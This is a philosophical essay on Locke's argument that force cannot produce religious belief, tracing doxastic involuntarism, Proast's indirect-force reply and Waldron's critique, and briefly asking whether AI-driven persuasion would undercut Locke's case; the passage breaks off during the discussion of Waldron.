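# Locke's argument that force cannot produce belief, and whether AI persuasion defeats it

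## What did Locke argue about force and belief?

The argument from belief is a defence of religious toleration that the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) published in 1689. Locke claimed that penalties cannot make anyone sincerely believe a religion, so a ruler cannot save people's souls by persecuting them. Toleration here means deliberately not suppressing a belief or practice that one thinks wrong, though one could try to. Critics have attacked the argument since 1690, mostly by arguing that force can shape belief indirectly. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a newer difficulty. If a ruler could change what people believe through their conversations with a machine, or through some other influence that involves no threat, the fact that penalties cannot produce belief might no longer protect anyone.

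### The setting

For most of Locke's life, English governments tried to keep everyone in one church. After the civil wars and the restoration of the monarchy in 1660, Parliament passed the Clarendon Code, a group of laws against dissenters, Protestants who would not worship as the Church of England prescribed. Clergy who refused the new terms lost their posts in August 1662. Edmund Calamy, whose father and grandfather were among them, later named 1,897 such ministers. According to History Today's *The Church of England's Great Ejection*, his twentieth-century editor A. G. Matthews reduced the list to 936 by removing the dead, the duplicates and the men who had already left in 1660.

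Parliament then turned to ordinary worshippers. Under the *Conventicle Act 1664*, anyone aged sixteen or over who attended an unauthorised religious meeting faced prison unless they paid a fine of up to £5. Under both this act and the *Conventicles Act 1670*, a justice's own written record of the offence counted as a conviction. *The church courts in Restoration England, 1660–c. 1689* (Åklundh, 2018) describes how the church courts, which Parliament had revived in 1661, could add admonition, fines, excommunication and even imprisonment. Quakers suffered heavily, partly because they would not swear oaths. In a petition to James II, summarised by the historian Neal, they reported that more than 350 Quakers had died in prison since 1660 and that 1,383 were still there.

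Events in France were worse. The Edict of Nantes (1598) had exempted French Protestants from conforming to the Catholic Church. Louis XIV revoked it in October 1685, and forced conversions followed. Thousands fled, and Goldie (2010) notes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that their flight brought the word "refugee" into English. Locke was already in exile. He had belonged to the circle of the Earl of Shaftesbury, a leader of the opposition to Charles II, and had left for the Dutch Republic when the government rounded up suspects after a failed plot to kill the king. He wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* there, in Latin, at the end of 1685. In *Locke on Toleration*, Richard Vernon treats the revocation as the event that most immediately prompted it.

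The Latin text came out at Gouda in April 1689 and William Popple's English translation in London about October. Between those dates, Parliament exempted most Protestant dissenters from the penalties. English readers have known the work in Popple's words ever since, and Popple tended to strengthen Locke's language. Goldie's notes to Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010) list examples, such as "vices" becoming "enormous vices". Locke said that Popple had worked without his authorisation, but he defended the English version in later controversy, so quoting it with some care is reasonable.

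Goldie finds that Locke's opponents made three charges against dissenters in their sermons and treatises: that they were seditious, that they broke the unity of a church which the creeds call one, and that their errors endangered their own souls and their neighbours'. Preachers defended compulsion with a verse from Luke's gospel in which a host tells his servants to "compel them to come in", following St Augustine in applying it to the church. The third charge makes compulsion look almost kind, because a fine is a small harm if it steers someone away from a false creed that leads to eternal torment. Locke's argument from belief is aimed at persecutors who had, or claimed to have, this concern for souls.

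### Three considerations

Locke begins by saying that people form a commonwealth only to protect their "civil interests", which are life, liberty, health, freedom from pain, and possessions such as money, land and houses. He then gives three considerations to show that the magistrate's power (the magistrate is his word for the holder of state power) is limited to these interests and does not extend to saving souls. Vernon calls them the argument from mandate, the argument from belief and the argument from error. Ferg and Hall (2022), in *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration*, sort them by their conclusions: enforcing true religion is impermissible, impossible and inadvisable.

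In the argument from mandate, Locke says that God has nowhere given one person the authority to compel another to a religion. Nor can the people have given it to their ruler, because "no man can so far abandon the care of his own salvation" as to let somebody else prescribe his faith. The claim about God depends on a reading of Scripture, particularly on the fact that the New Testament gives no instructions for a Christian state. The claim about consent fits the social contract theory of Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, also published in 1689, in which a state has only the powers that reasonable people would hand over to it. But Locke supports the claim about consent by adding that nobody could "conform his faith to the dictates of another" even if he wanted to. So the argument from mandate, as he first states it, relies partly on the argument from belief. If minds turn out to be easy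 to change, it becomes important whether the argument from mandate can succeed without that support.

Next comes the argument from belief. The magistrate's power "consists only in outward force", while true religion "consists in the inward persuasion of the mind". Confiscation, imprisonment and torture cannot make people change "the inward judgement that they have framed of things". None of this was new in 1689. Vernon quotes the Leveller pamphleteer William Walwyn, who had made the same case for toleration earlier in the century, and traces the underlying thought about the limits of state power back to Augustine, the very authority whom the persecutors cited. (Augustine changed his mind.)

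The argument from error supposes, for the sake of argument, that force can produce belief. Locke says that there is one true way to heaven and that princes disagree about religion as much as they do about everything else. If every prince could impose his creed, "one country alone would be in the right", and people would "owe their eternal happiness or misery to the places of their nativity". Locke is asking how many souls would be saved if all rulers were permitted to use force and did so, so he does not need to show that any particular ruler is mistaken. Popple's English translation makes the passage sound more contemptuous than it was in Locke's Latin. The line about religions set up by "ignorance, ambition, or superstition" is largely Popple's, and the Latin refers instead to accepting the doctrines that a prince imposes.

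### The argument from belief, step by step

Locke wrote in running prose and did not number anything. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from belief goes roughly like this:

1. Salvation requires sincere belief. Outward worship without it saves nobody. (This premise is theological.)
2. What the magistrate has, and other people lack, is the power to command under threat of penalties. (This concerns means: it identifies the tool that is special to the office.)
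3. Penalties can change what people do and profess, but they cannot convince anyone that a doctrine is true. (This is psychological.)
4. It is irrational to pursue an end by a means that cannot produce it. (This concerns the relation of means to ends.)
5. So it is irrational for a magistrate to use penalties in order to save souls.

Locke's argument depends on its theological premise more than it seems to. He thinks insincere worship is worse than useless because it adds hypocrisy to a person's other sins, so forced conformity leaves its victims further from heaven than they were. He also compares religion with medicine. A man may recover through a remedy he has no faith in, Locke says, but "I cannot be saved by a religion that I distrust". The argument therefore does not apply to everything a state might force on people, since a compulsory medicine can cure someone who resents it. Compulsion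 fails in religion because a state of mind is part of the end itself.

Locke's psychological premise is that force cannot produce belief. A £5 fine gives a dissenter a reason to stay away from a meeting, but no reason to think that the doctrine preached there is false, just as (in Goldie's comparison) a schoolmaster's rod cannot persuade a child that an equation is true. Locke backs the premise with two further claims. One is that belief "does not depend upon our will", so a law commanding belief commands what people have no power to do. The other is that "only light and evidence" can change opinions, and that suffering supplies neither.

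The remark about light and evidence is much broader than Locke needs. His argument requires only that penalties do not convince, but he asserts that nothing except evidence does. Someone could refute the broad claim by showing that flattery, repetition or a drug changes opinions, without refuting the narrow one about penalties. Locke does not always keep to the broad claim. Later in the *Letter* he says that truth has no need of force to enter people's minds, but that errors "prevail by the assistance of foreign and borrowed succours". Perhaps he means only that false religions hold public power with the help of princes. If he means that people come to believe false religions because of that help, he has admitted that something other than evidence produces belief, and that it works best for falsehoods.

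The numbered argument also has a gap at the end. It shows that persecution for the sake of souls is pointless, but Locke concludes something stronger, that the care of souls "cannot belong to the civil magistrate". He needs another premise to reach that conclusion, for instance that an office does not include any task which its special tool cannot perform. That premise is plausible, but a defender of compulsion could reject it. As Vernon observes, the argument from belief appeals to the rationality of the ruler, who would be wasting effort, whereas the argument from mandate appeals to the rationality of subjects, who would be foolish to grant such a power. Locke rests neither argument on the injury to the person who goes to prison, though he says plenty about that injury elsewhere in the *Letter*.

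### Persuading and commanding

In the *Letter*, Locke allows rulers to take part in religious argument. He considers the objection that the magistrate might use arguments to draw people to the truth. "I grant it," he replies, "but this is common to him with other men." A ruler keeps the ordinary freedom to teach, advise and correct, but Locke denies that the office adds anything to that freedom, for "it is one thing to persuade, another to command". Later he calls teaching and persuading a "charitable care" of souls, which nobody may deny to anyone, and contrasts it with a "magisterial care" that works through laws and punishments.

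In current terms, Locke contrasts coercion with rational persuasion. Coercion makes people comply through force or the threat of penalties. Rational persuasion changes people's minds by offering reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. Locke's argument restricts which of these methods the state may use, but not which subjects it may address or how much persuading a ruler may do. A king could preach every Sunday and pay a thousand other preachers without doing anything Locke rules out in this passage, though Locke might well have objected to the taxes that paid for them.

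Manipulation fits neither side of Locke's contrast between penalties and persuasion. It means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, without threatening them. Locke was familiar with deceit. He says that laws should protect people's goods and health from "the fraud and violence of others", and he complains that clergy have used the name of the Church "to throw dust in the people's eyes". But in the *Letter* he never asks whether a ruler could use deceit to produce the sincere belief that penalties fail to produce. As the argument from belief is worded, its objection to penalties does not apply to such a ruler, since he imposes none. Locke's permission to persuade does not cover him either, because it is limited to reasoning and exhortation.

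### If penalties could convince

Readers often overlook the concession that opens Locke's argument from error. Even if "the force of penalties were capable to convince and change men's minds", Locke says, this would "not help at all to the salvation of their souls". (Popple's "though" means "even if" here.) For the sake of argument, Locke gives up the premise that force cannot change minds, which critics have attacked ever since, and says that his conclusion still holds. So a proof that force can change minds would defeat the argument from belief but would not by itself defeat the case for toleration. Jonas Proast, the Oxford chaplain who replied to Locke in 1690 that moderate penalties can make people listen to arguments, still had to answer Locke's other considerations.

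Locke's readers disagree about how much those other considerations add. Proast thought that all three came down to the argument from belief, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron agreed with him three centuries later. Vernon disagrees. He notes that Locke hardly defended the claim about belief in his replies to Proast and turned to what a state has authority to do, which suggests that mandate mattered most to him. Goldie likewise thinks Locke's main argument was the separation of church and state.

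Locke's own ranking of his arguments does not settle the question. Well into the *Letter* he says that the "principal consideration", which "absolutely determines this controversy", is that even if the magistrate's religion is the true one, following it is not safe for someone who is not "thoroughly persuaded" of it. This uses only the theological premise of the argument from belief and does not depend on what penalties can or cannot do. It protects people who remain unconvinced, so it gives little help against a ruler who could convince everyone, unless Locke would have insisted that the persuasion must come about in the right way.

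### Where the argument stops

The argument from belief works only against a ruler who wants sincere belief. Of the three charges against dissenters, it answers the charge of error. A government worried about sedition can be content with obedience, and one worried about schism may settle for church attendance. Vernon points out that some rulers do not care about changing minds and just want people to conform. Locke has a retort for anyone who says that people should at least profess the right creed ("A sweet religion, indeed, that obliges men to dissemble and tell lies"), and he asks why a magistrate who is not trying to save souls should bother with articles of faith at all. This is effective against a hypocrite, but it does not answer a ruler who openly wants uniformity for the sake of order. Locke has separate arguments against that ruler. He holds that a church is a voluntary society which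 people may leave as freely as they join, and that oppression causes the unrest which rulers blame on dissent.

Locke had earlier used the claim about belief to argue against toleration. In two tracts of 1660–62, which he left unpublished, he defended the magistrate's right to impose a uniform worship. One of his reasons, as Vernon recounts, was that rulers can command only outward behaviour, so a subject's beliefs remain untouched and he has no grounds to object on conscience. In 1685 Locke used the same premise to support toleration. By then he had changed his mind about how conformity affects public order, and he took more seriously how closely people tie their forms of worship to their faith.

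The *Letter* also lets the state regulate religious conduct for worldly reasons. If washing infants prevents disease, Locke says, the magistrate may order it, but he may not order baptism to purify their souls. If disease has killed many cattle, he may forbid all slaughter of calves, even though this stops a congregation from sacrificing one. In each case the law's purpose determines whether it is legitimate, and a legitimate law may burden worshippers as heavily as an illegitimate one.

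Ferg and Hall question the theological premise that true religion consists in inward belief. They argue that this idea is specifically Christian, a legacy of councils and creeds. Judaism, Islam and most other traditions put more weight on practice, which is outward action that a law can compel. This is awkward for Locke, who wanted toleration for Jews, Muslims and pagans too, because his argument that force cannot produce true religion fails as stated for religions in which correct observance is what counts. Ferg and Hall try to rebuild all three of Locke's arguments to cover religions of practice, partly by arguing that practices resist coercion more than one would expect. That may be right, but it is a different argument from one about the nature of the understanding.

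Locke refused toleration to atheists, arguing that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist", who fears no divine punishment for breaking them. The argument from belief does not protect atheists, because a magistrate who punishes them to keep contracts and testimony reliable is not trying to convert them. Locke also refused toleration to any church whose members, by joining, put themselves under the protection and service of another prince. His example was a Muslim who owes blind obedience to the Mufti of Constantinople, but Catholics were the obvious target. Goldie reads their exclusion as conditional. Locke thought transubstantiation absurd but harmless, and refused to tolerate only the doctrines that a pope may depose heretic princes and that Catholics need not keep faith with heretics. This implied that Catholics who rejected both doctrines could be tolerated, and eighteenth-century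 Catholics set out to show that their church did not bind them to either.

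## If nobody can believe at will, does it follow that nobody can be made to believe?

Locke supported his premise that force cannot produce belief by claiming that belief "does not depend upon our will". Philosophers now call this doxastic involuntarism, the view that people cannot adopt a belief simply by deciding to. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* borrows an illustration from the philosopher Susanna Rinard. Some miners are stuck in a cave, and a rich eccentric will rescue them only if they believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A miner can say that the number is even, swear to it and bet on it. But it seems he cannot believe it, because he has no more reason to think it even than odd, and threatening him with prison would not help.

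The American philosopher William Alston, whose 1988 paper shaped the current debate, asked readers whether they could start believing, for $500 million, that the United States is still a British colony. Their inability to do so shows only that people cannot choose to believe what they know to be false. The miner has no evidence that the number is odd, yet he still can't choose to believe that it is even.

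He could *accept* that the number is even, meaning he could resolve to act as if it were. Alston thought that people who seem to choose a belief about an uncertain matter are often doing this instead. Penalties are quite good at producing acceptance. Locke needs the distinction because he thinks acceptance without belief does not save anyone's soul.

Some Christian thinkers would have rejected Locke's premise that nobody can believe at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most medieval thinkers in western Europe thought the will takes part in faith, and Thomas Aquinas held that the will, drawn by the hope of eternal happiness, commands the intellect to assent. The fourteenth-century Dominican Robert Holcot disagreed, saying that anyone who consults his own experience will find that he cannot order himself to take one side of an open question.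 Most philosophers now agree with Holcot. Roeber rejects this view, known as doxastic involuntarism, but even he calls it "virtually epistemological orthodoxy" in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*.

### What Locke left to the will

Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published at the end of 1689, gives the account of belief that he only hints at in the *Letter*. In a chapter on how people come to believe improbable things, he writes that assent, his word for taking something to be true because it seems probable, "is no more in our power than knowledge". Just as a man who looks at an object in daylight cannot help seeing it, a man who has fully examined a question cannot help assenting to the side that looks more probable to him. For example, nobody who knows any history can doubt that Julius Caesar lived.

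Locke thinks people can choose whether to inquire and where to look, just as they can choose where to turn their eyes. Some men, he says, will not open a letter that they expect to contain bad news. People can also withhold assent when the evidence is unclear, by telling themselves that the argument may contain a hidden fallacy or that somebody else could answer it. In such cases, he writes, "assent, suspense, or dissent, are often voluntary actions". Without some such freedom, he thinks, nobody could be at fault for ignorance or error.

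These concessions give penalties more influence over belief than Locke allows in the *Letter*. He says that in an unclear case a man may content himself with the proofs he has, if they favour the opinion that suits his "inclination or interest", and stop looking. A £5 fine changes a man's interest, so a wavering dissenter who has heard one decent argument for conforming now has a reason to stop there. Locke describes a covetous man who has probability on one side of his reasoning and money on the other, and says "it is easy to foresee which will outweigh". So a fine can affect what a man believes without his choosing to believe it.

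Much of the chapter concerns beliefs that people hold because of what others have done to them. In some countries, Locke says, laws and "strict guards" keep people ignorant, and they have to swallow the national religion as foolish patients swallow a quack's pills. Parents and nurses slip doctrines into children's minds, where custom and education rivet them "beyond all possibility of being pulled out again". As adults, the children cannot remember learning these doctrines and take them for the voice of God. Locke's example is an intelligent Catholic who has heard all his life that the Church or the pope cannot err, and so believes that what he sees to be bread is flesh. Locke adds that relying on the opinions of one's friends, party or country keeps more people in error than all the other false standards of probability combined.

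Locke might answer that much of this is not really belief. At the end of the chapter he says that most partisans of most sects "have no thought, no opinion at all" about the doctrines they fight over, and follow their leaders like common soldiers. That may be true of many people who conform, but the Catholic believes his doctrine so firmly that he discounts his own eyesight.

### Williams's argument

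Locke relied on experience. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973), tried to show that believing at will is impossible for any creature whatever. People cannot blush at will either, but Williams thought this was just a fact about how they happen to be made. Belief is different because beliefs "aim at truth": to believe something is to take it to be true. A Harvard seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), reconstructs his main argument roughly as follows:

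1. If someone can believe things at will, she must be able to know that she can.
2. To know this, she must be able to know, of some belief she now holds, that she acquired it at will.
3. If she acquired a belief at will, she acquired it whether or not it was true.
4. She cannot hold a belief while knowing that she acquired it whether or not it was true and that she has no better basis for it now.
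5. So nobody can believe at will.

Suppose a miner somehow made himself believe that the number of stars is even. If he remembered doing it to get out of the cave, he would see that he had no reason to think the number is even, and the belief probably could not survive.

In *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), Jonathan Bennett answered with an imaginary community called Credam. Credamites can will themselves to believe things for which they already have some evidence, but as soon as one succeeds, he forgets that he did it. If somebody tells him, he usually loses the belief and then remembers willing it; otherwise he refuses to believe what he was told. Each Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes believes at will, but never knows this about a belief he still holds. If this story is coherent, the second step is false. Hieronymi, in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), thinks the example succeeds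 against Williams's argument as Williams gave it.

Bennett still thought Williams's conclusion was right, but admitted that he could not find a sound argument for it. Hieronymi offers one. The offer of rescue convinces the miner that it would be good to believe that the number is even. However strong that reason becomes, it doesn't show that the number is even. This explains quite well why a threat is useless as an argument for a creed.

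Williams's argument depends on what a person knows about the origin of her own belief. The Credamites have to forget how they got a belief because each of them both changes the belief and has to hold it. If somebody else changes a woman's belief without telling her, she has nothing to forget. Bennett points out that Williams had moral objections to hypnotism and brainwashing but thought it perfectly coherent that they could produce beliefs.

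### Direct and indirect control

Alston distinguished several ways people might control what they believe. A person has basic control over things she can simply do, such as raising an arm or picturing an elephant. She has immediate control over opening a door, which she can do at once if the hinges work. Long-range control takes repeated effort over weeks or months, as in lowering one's blood pressure. He also described a weaker relation, influence, in which a person's actions affect her beliefs without reliably producing the one she wants. He argued that people can influence their beliefs but have no basic or immediate control over them, and that long-range attempts fail too often to count as control.

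Richard Feldman found an exception to the claim that nobody can believe at will. Someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can switch them on and see that they are. Governments can do this to other people on a much larger scale. If a king wants his subjects to believe that the country has a strong navy, he can build one. He cannot change whether the doctrine of the Trinity is true, so Feldman's method is of little use to a persecutor who cares about creeds. It would be more useful to a ruler who cares about political beliefs, since many of them concern things he can alter or fake.

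The French mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended a slower method. In the *Pensées* (1670), he argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. He told the reader who accepts this argument but still cannot believe to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, because this will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". These practices give the reader no new proof of God's existence, but *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* interprets them as changing his standards, so that evidence he used to find unconvincing begins to convince him.

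Pascal's advice was for someone willing to follow it, but a state can order people to follow it. In *Why shouldn't we compel them to come in?* (Oxford University Press), the historian of philosophy Nicholas Jolley explains that a defender of persecution can agree that belief is not directly voluntary and still fine people for staying away from church, hoping that they will come to believe once there. Jonas Proast made essentially this reply to Locke. Whether it succeeds depends on how often such methods work, and Alston doubted that they often do.

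### From "not at will" to "not by others"

Even if nobody can believe at will, it does not follow that nobody can be made to believe, because what a person cannot control may still be under someone else's control. A man cannot blush at will, for example, but a friend can make him blush by telling an embarrassing story. Similarly, a person cannot fall asleep at will, but an anaesthetist can put them to sleep.

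Doxastic involuntarism does not rule out belief caused by threats. Hieronymi remarks that a sufficiently terrifying threat might cause a person to find herself believing something, and that this would still not be believing at will, though she does not argue that it ever happens. Bennett describes a case in which a threat works as evidence. A man who threatens to kick anyone who doubts that he makes threats has given them good reason to stop doubting it. This example is of little use for enforcing religious belief, but it shows that Locke needs a separate reason for thinking that penalties never change minds about religion.

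Doxastic involuntarism makes people more vulnerable in one respect. If they cannot adopt a belief by deciding to, they often cannot refuse one that way either. Thomas Hobbes told Descartes that when something is proved by valid arguments or "reported as credible, we believe it whether we want to or not". Someone who controls what looks credible therefore controls much of what people believe. On Locke's account, people can still protect themselves by deciding whether to inquire and where to look, but a ruler who licenses printers and preachers influences those decisions too.

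If people can only have a duty to do what is in their power, doxastic involuntarism implies, as Jolley says, that nobody can have a duty to believe a doctrine just because the law orders it. Punishing a man for failing to believe is therefore unjust, much as punishing him for failing to fall in love would be. But this objection applies only to laws that command belief itself, not to a law that commands church attendance or to a ruler who changes people's beliefs without commanding anything.

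To get from doxastic involuntarism to the conclusion that rulers cannot make anyone believe, the argument has to run something like this:

1. Nobody can adopt a belief by deciding to.
2. Commands and penalties work by getting people to decide to do things.
3. So commands and penalties cannot produce belief directly.
4. No other method open to the ruler reaches the causes of belief.
5. So the ruler cannot make anyone believe.

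The fourth line is a further premise, and Locke does not defend it in the *Letter*. Taken strictly, it was false in 1689, since the *Essay* describes how censorship and early teaching produce beliefs that last a lifetime. A weaker version, that no method open to the ruler could reliably convert adults who had already made up their minds, was probably true of the English dissenters. Persecutors could cite some evidence against it. St Augustine, in a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023), reports that members of the Donatist church in North Africa thanked God for the laws against them, because fear had driven them to examine the truth. But Augustine had taken part in that dispute, and people living under penal laws had good reason to tell a bishop that they were grateful.

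Even the weaker version depends on the technology rulers have, so it could be true in one century and false in the next. Williams may have been right that no creature could ever believe at will, but it would not follow that no ruler could ever influence the causes of belief.

Alston's doubts about long-range control offer little reassurance either. He was asking whether a person can manage her own beliefs, and someone who tries usually knows what she is doing, which gets in the way. Another agent can try to change her beliefs without her knowing. Rulers can also accept a much lower success rate. A method that converts one person in ten is unreliable for any particular person who wants to acquire a belief, but it would convert half a million people in a country of five million.

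In 1990 Bennett imagined a man who could convince himself that tomorrow would be fine by snapping his fingers. He wrote that people have "no such fast, reliable techniques" for producing belief without evidence, but that nothing in the concept of belief rules them out. A ruler might not need such techniques. If he had a persuader that could find the argument each subject would find convincing, he could change their beliefs through "light and evidence", the means Locke himself left open.

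## Did Proast and Waldron already defeat the argument?

Jonas Proast agreed with Locke that only evidence changes minds, and he used this premise to defend penalties. If people will not look at the evidence, he reasoned, a magistrate can use force to make them look.

Proast dated his reply 27 March 1690, less than a year after Parliament exempted most Protestant dissenters from the penal laws, a concession that Goldie says he resented. Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*, took only twenty-eight pages, because he thought Locke had offered a single argument. He set it out in five steps, which come to this:

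1. There is only one true religion.
2. Nobody can be saved by it without believing it to be true.
3. Reason and argument produce this belief, and force does not.
4. So force is of no use at all for promoting true religion and saving souls.
5. So nobody has a right to use force for that purpose.

Proast accepted the first three steps and even repeated Locke's remark that outward force cannot compel the understanding. But the fourth step does not follow from the third. Force that convinces nobody "by its own proper Efficacy" may still help "indirectly and at a distance" by bringing people to consider arguments that do convince them. Similarly, truant officers help more children learn arithmetic by making them go to school, even though the officers don't teach it.

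### Thorns and briars

Proast still had to show that people need force. He granted that it would be unnecessary if everyone sought salvation with proper care. But he also believed that an honest seeker always finds the truth, so he took the great variety of religions as proof that most people had not looked properly. He thought they pick up a religion from their education, from people they admire or from worldly advantage, then grow fond of it because it is theirs, as parents dote on their children. If somebody challenges them, they read only writers who defend their own side and become more certain than before. Much of this resembles what Locke says in his *Essay*.

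People in this condition ignore advice and pleading, so Proast thought the only human means left was "to lay Thorns and Briars" in the wrong road. Suppose the magistrate fines a dissenter for belonging to a congregation in which he has settled comfortably. The fine gives him no reason to think its doctrine false, but it gives him a reason to ask whether a doctrine he has never examined is worth the money. To answer, he has to examine it, and a minister of the established church is ready with arguments. If he then changes his mind, he does so because of those arguments. Goldie compares Proast's view of the sects to how people now think about cults, whose members may have to leave the group physically before anyone can reason with them.

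Proast ruled out burning, maiming, confiscation of estates and "noisom Prisons", which he thought both cruel and self-defeating. He argued that the victims take the cruelty as proof that the religion behind it is false and look no further, while spectators suspect that people who endure so much must have a good cause. The right amount of force, in his view, is whatever will ordinarily get "men of common discretion" to weigh the matter carefully. He called the amount the only point in the whole subject open to controversy, but never said how much force that is.

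Proast thought nobody could have a right to use force to save souls if it were useless, but that if it was useful and necessary, somebody must have that right. Otherwise God would have left mankind without the means of salvation. He thought the obvious person to hold the right was the ruler. He did not worry much about rulers with a false religion, because he thought their penalties would only make people examine the dispute. Anyone who found the ruler mistaken would at least know why, after suffering "some tolerable Inconveniences".

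Proast was right about the logic, but he gave no example of a dissenter whom moderate penalties had led to examine his religion and change his mind. He said there was no reason to doubt that the method would succeed with people who are "not altogether incurable". Locke replied that the same could be said of eating fish in Lent, which will cure everyone who is not incurable by it.

### What Locke conceded

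Locke answered the same year with *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (in volume six of *The Works of John Locke*), writing as if he were someone else who had read and liked the first *Letter*. He published a much longer *Third Letter* in 1692 and left a fourth unfinished when he died.

Locke conceded Proast's main point at once. Proast had said that force may do some service indirectly and at a distance, and Locke replied, "I grant it: make your best of it." He explained that the first *Letter* had never said force could not help anyone by accident. He added that God can use whatever he likes, and that Christ once cured a blind man with clay and spittle. The *Letter* had denied only that force has a "proper efficacy" to produce belief, and Proast denied that as well.

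This is not quite a fair account of the first *Letter*, where Locke wrote that penalties are "no ways capable to produce such belief". Perhaps he was thinking only of direct effects. If so, he had not shown that persecution for the sake of souls is irrational, because it can be rational to use a means that works indirectly. Farmers, for example, plough to get bread, even though ploughing has no proper efficacy to produce it.

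So Locke needed another reason for thinking penalties irrational, and he found it in their likely results. A defender of force must consider "not only what it may, but what it is likely to produce". A sword thrust has saved a man's life by opening a hidden abscess, but that doesn't make stabbing a form of surgery. The French galleys may have turned some frivolous Protestants into serious ones. If a possible good result were enough to justify penalties, Locke says, it would also justify all the cruelties that Proast had renounced. The dispute was now about whether penalties do more good than harm, which cannot be settled by reflecting on the nature of belief.

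### Whom to punish, and for how long

Locke's most repeated complaint is that Proast's penalties would fall on the wrong people. A law against dissent punishes a man who has studied the question for years along with a man who has never thought about it. Locke compares it to a law that punishes everyone who stammers but is defended as a measure against swearing. Careless conformists go unpunished, and Locke suspects that they make up a larger share of the national church than of the dissenting congregations, since people who do not care about their souls will go wherever they can expect protection and promotion. When a dissenter gives in and conforms, no one checks whether he has thought about the question. Men took the sacrament "to obtain licences to sell ale". In the *Third Letter* Locke asks whether such a law should punish "a sober Dissenter" who cares about his salvation or a debauched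 conformist who does not.

A legislator could repair some of this by requiring everyone, whatever their church, to attend the same instruction, and fining only those who stayed away. Locke thought no magistrate would do this, because it would mean admitting that members of his own church were ignorant of the way to salvation. Locke was probably right about the magistrates of 1690. But this is a stronger objection to England's actual laws, which nobody had designed for Proast's purpose, than to indirect force as such.

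It is harder to say when the penalties should stop. If a dissenter says that he has considered the matter and still disagrees, nobody can check. To examine thoroughly everything in dispute between Catholics and Protestants, a ploughman would have to leave his fields to learn Greek and Latin, and an artisan would have to sell his tools to buy the works of the church fathers. If a less thorough examination is enough, Proast has to say how thorough it must be. If people must go on until they find the truth, somebody has to judge whether they have found it, and without a judge the magistrate is like a schoolmaster who whips a boy to make him find "the square root of a number you do not know". A dissenter who considers and remains unconvinced is still a dissenter, so the law goes on fining him. Locke concludes that the penalties must "either never begin upon dissenters, or never cease".

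A legislator might try requiring dissenters to pass an examination showing that they understood the established church's arguments, without having to agree with them. But Proast wanted dissenters to weigh the arguments fairly, and the examination would test only whether they had learned them.

Proast's own answer largely supported Locke's case. In a second reply (1691), which Goldie quotes, he wrote that the penalties should last as long as people reject the true religion after receiving sufficient evidence of it, since it is then "impossible for any man innocently to reject the true religion." On this view, a dissenter's failure to agree counts as proof that he has not considered properly, so punishing people to make them think is in practice the same as punishing them until they agree.

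Proast had also written approvingly of countries where "moderate Penal Laws" had established true religion. Locke took him to include England, and went through the statutes. In 1559 the fine for missing church was a shilling each time. When that did not work, Parliament raised it in 1581 to £20 a month, dozens of times as much. A few years later, people who did not keep up the payments could lose all their goods and two thirds of their land. By 1593 they faced prison and then banishment, and death if they refused to go or came back. Locke asked where, on Proast's principles, these penalties could have stopped. A legislator who judges the right amount of force by whether it works has a reason to increase it every time it fails.

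### Weighing under threat

Even if the dissenter does examine his religion, he does so with the fine in mind. Locke says that threatening a man with punishment and offering him the hope of promotion will no more make him weigh impartially than bribing and threatening a judge will make him "judge uprightly". This is a serious objection to Proast, who had asked for a careful and impartial examination. It would not trouble a ruler who only wants people to end up with the right creed, and who might welcome a biased examination.

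Locke returns to prejudice in the *Third Letter*. He says force cannot make people lay aside their prejudices unless it can show them which of their opinions are prejudices. A prejudice looks like an established truth to the person who holds it. A Muslim who has never questioned that the Koran is divine is in the same position as a Christian who has never questioned the Bible, and a fine shows neither of them where to begin doubting. Proast could fairly reply that his minister was supposed to show them, but the minister has prejudices too, and no one fines him to make him examine them.

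Locke's other main objection is that indirect force promotes falsehood at least as well as truth. A magistrate in France can fine people until they consider the arguments for going to mass. Locke estimates that fewer than one ruler in ten has the true religion, and perhaps fewer than one in a hundred, so if all rulers adopted Proast's method, it would do ten or a hundred times as much harm as good. In the unfinished *Fourth Letter*, he still argued that a ruler can only go by his own persuasion of what is true, and that rulers with false religions are persuaded too.

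Proast argued in his defence that an honest examination leads to the truth, whoever orders it. Locke answers with the story of two scholarly brothers named Reynolds, one Protestant and one Catholic, who exchanged papers about their religious differences. Each converted the other, and neither could then argue his brother back. At least one of these learned men had examined the question and reasoned himself into error. Ordinary people are presumably in more danger of error when the law makes them listen to the trained ministers of a false church.

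This is Locke's best argument against Proast, but it fits badly with the suggestion that force has little effect on belief. If penalties could not affect belief, they would do little for false religions either, yet Locke thinks they do a great deal. He writes that if Spain gave up the Inquisition and France its dragoons, and both allowed toleration instead, the true religion would gain. So he needs force to be effective in Spain and France but not in England. His explanation, from the first *Letter*, is that error needs outside help and truth does not. That may be so, but then a ruler who privately doubts whether his creed would survive an open contest has a good reason to persecute.

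### Waldron and the censor

Jeremy Waldron revived Proast's objection nearly three hundred years later in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). He put the history aside, asked whether Locke's case could dissuade anyone from persecution "here and now", and found it "inadequate and unconvincing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron leaves aside the Christian arguments and takes Locke's main position to be that a persecutor who wants to change beliefs is irrational because force is the wrong means.

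One of Waldron's complaints is that Locke's argument is directed only at the persecutor. Its objection to torture is that it wastes the torturer's time, which leaves out the harm to the victim. If the torturer found a method that worked, the argument would give him no reason to stop. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks Waldron is badly wrong to say that Locke took the persecutors' side in this way. Tate has a point about the *Letter* as a whole, but Waldron's complaint seems fair of the argument from belief taken alone.

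His other objection is that force can affect belief indirectly. What people believe depends on what they read, who teaches them and whom they talk to, and a government can control all of these by threatening people.
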